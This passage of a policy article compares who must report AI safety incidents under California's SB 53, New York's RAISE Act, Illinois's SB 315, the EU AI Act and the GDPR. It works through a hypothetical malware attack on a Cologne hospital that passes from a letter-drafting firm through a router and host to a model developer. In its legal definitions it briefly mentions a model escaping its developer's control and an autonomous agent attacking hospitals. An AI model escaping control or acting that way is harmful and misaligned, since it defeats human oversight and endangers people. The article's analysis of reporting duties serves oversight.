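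Illinois followed with SB 315. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, all frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones must publish safety frameworks.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
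| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

California and Illinois shorten this deadline to 24 hours for urgent dangers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's trigger as an imminent public threat. In Illinois, a developer must also warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

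The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but sources disagree about when developers must start reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the main duties, including incident reports. A cautious developer would prepare to report from January 2027.

All three states require reports of "critical safety incidents", a much narrower category than Europe's serious incidents. In California, these include harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used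 a model to write malware but ran the attack personally, it would probably not count, even if it killed 60 people.

An incident can also be reportable if someone dies or is injured because of a loss of control over the model or unauthorised access to its weights. Unauthorised access hardly applies to an open model, because anyone may download the weights. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that Illinois, like the other two states, excludes harm from information that was already public.

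An independent host or router that has never trained a frontier model has no duty to report under any of these laws. A cloud company that trains its own frontier models must report incidents involving those models, but not incidents involving another company's model that it hosts. If Google discovered a critical safety incident involving Claude on its cloud, Anthropic would have to report it.

Hosts can report voluntarily, since all three states also let members of the public report incidents. The form should not take long. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists the contents of a New York report as the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, and does not mention prompts.

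A report in one of these states may not help other hosts of the same model. California can share reports within government but exempts them from its public records law. The incident rules in Europe and the three states don't require the authorities or the developer to warn every host.

### One attack, four companies

Suppose the firm that drafts letters for landlords is in New York. It sends requests through a router to a host in Germany, which runs an open model from a developer in California. The developer trained the model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, offers the weights in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice.

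On 1 March 2027, one of the firm's users gets the model to write malware, and the host's classifier flags the request. A week later, the user uses the malware to attack a hospital in Cologne, and a patient dies. Police find the user's conversation with the letter-drafting tool and contact the firm on 15 March. The developer learns of its model's connection to the attack from a news article on 22 March.

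| Company | When it learns of a problem | What the AI incident laws require |
|---|---|---|
| Host, Germany | 1 March, but only that a request looked dangerous | No report |
| Letter-drafting firm, New York | 15 March | No report |
| Router | When the firm or the police contact it | No report |
| Developer, California | 22 March | Report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable |

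The developer has ten days to report the death and five to report a serious cyberattack, so its first report is due by 27 March. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital, and the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, the deadline is 24 March, 23 days after the host's classifier flagged the request.

The developer also needs the host's records to explain what happened. If the host deletes prompts after 30 days, it will delete this one on 31 March, shortly after the first report, so a developer that waits until its first four-week update to ask for the prompt will be too late. With zero data retention, the host would have had no copy even on 2 March.

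None of the American laws requires a report in this case, because one person died and the attacker was in control. The developer would have to report if the user instead told an AI agent built on the model to attack hospitals and left it to work alone, and more than 50 people died or were seriously injured. If the developer discovered this on 22 March, it would have to report to New York by 25 March and to California by 6 April. Illinois would also require a report by 25 March if its reporting duty has begun. The host, router and firm would still have no duty under these laws.

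Whether the companies must report also depends on the model. If training it had taken 3.6 × 10²⁴ calculations and the Commission had not designated it as posing systemic risk, none of the four companies would have to report even the larger attack under the rules for frontier and systemic-risk models.

### When a thief takes prompts from the host

Data-protection law, by contrast, gives a duty to the company that discovers a breach. The EU's GDPR distinguishes a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, from a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 33, a processor that becomes aware of a personal data breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours to inform the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the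 people affected.

Suppose an intruder copies the landlords' prompts, which include tenants' names and addresses, from the same German host. The letter-drafting firm is normally the controller, and the router and host are processors. Although the firm is in New York, the host must follow the GDPR's rules for processors because it is in Germany. The host's customer is the router, so the host will usually tell the router, which must then tell the firm.

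The 72-hour deadline applies to the firm only if the GDPR covers it, for example because it offers its tool to landlords in Europe. Otherwise, American state laws on data breaches determine whether it has to warn anyone. The developer is not part of this reporting chain because it never handled the prompts.

The GDPR doesn't give processors a fixed number of hours, so the host and router could each take several days and disagree about whether that was too long. A contract can set a firm deadline. The GDPR may also change, though Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a separate EU proposal to amend it and other laws still had to go through the legislative process.

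This duty covers personal data that leaks from the host, but not harm that a user causes with the model's answers. In the Cologne case, the host doesn't have to tell anyone about the malware, but if somebody stole the prompt that requested it, along with the user's name, the host would have to report the theft.

### Who pays for the harm

Reporting an incident doesn't decide who has to compensate the victims. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. New York's RAISE Act doesn't give victims a right to sue, so they would need to use other laws, such as those on negligence. The state enforces the act, and Davis Polk describes the state's powers as applying to large frontier developers.

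Europe's revised Product Liability Directive may shift some claims toward operators and deployers. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation from the manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable. Victims would have to show that the product was defective, which could be difficult when a criminal deliberately misused it.

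### Developer, operator or both

The European Commission puts particular responsibility on developers because one model can end up in many products. A developer can compare incidents from different hosts and is best placed to correct the model. This approach also spares small companies. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that businesses making only small changes to a model should not be "unduly burdened".

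The weakness of this approach is that a developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Even the developer of a closed model may not know about one. AWS doesn't send Anthropic the text of Claude Fable requests on Bedrock, so Anthropic might depend on AWS to tell it about an incident there.

The argument for giving operators a duty to report is that they control the service, so they can stop a customer and save the evidence. The European Union relied on similar reasoning when it suggested that companies controlling an image generator could report misuse. According to act legal, the Commission warns that signs of a coming incident are often scattered, and that companies may lose or overwrite them before the provider hears of the incident. The Commission concludes that providers should keep better records, but for an open model, the hosts hold those records.

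A broad reporting duty on operators would have drawbacks. A host that had to report every dangerous-looking request would send the authorities many innocent prompts and might have to give up zero data retention. A firm with a dozen employees would also need someone to handle the reports.

At least one American bill would require both developers and some other companies to report incidents. Illinois state representative Daniel Didech introduced HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, in the 2025–26 session. The bill proposes a system through which large frontier developers, "large chatbot providers" and members of the public could report safety incidents. It would also require chatbot providers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. It could cover a deployer with a popular chatbot, or an operator that runs its own, but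 it is unclear whether it would cover a host that sells only to other businesses.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these drawbacks. It could require hosts, routers and deployers to tell the developer within 72 hours of learning that its model contributed to serious harm. They would report only what they already knew, so they could still offer zero data retention. A suspicious request alone would not require a report. They would also have to send a copy to the AI Office or state authority, in case the developer had closed or didn't reply. In the Cologne case, the letter-drafting firm would have had to warn the developer by 18 March, four days before the developer read the news.
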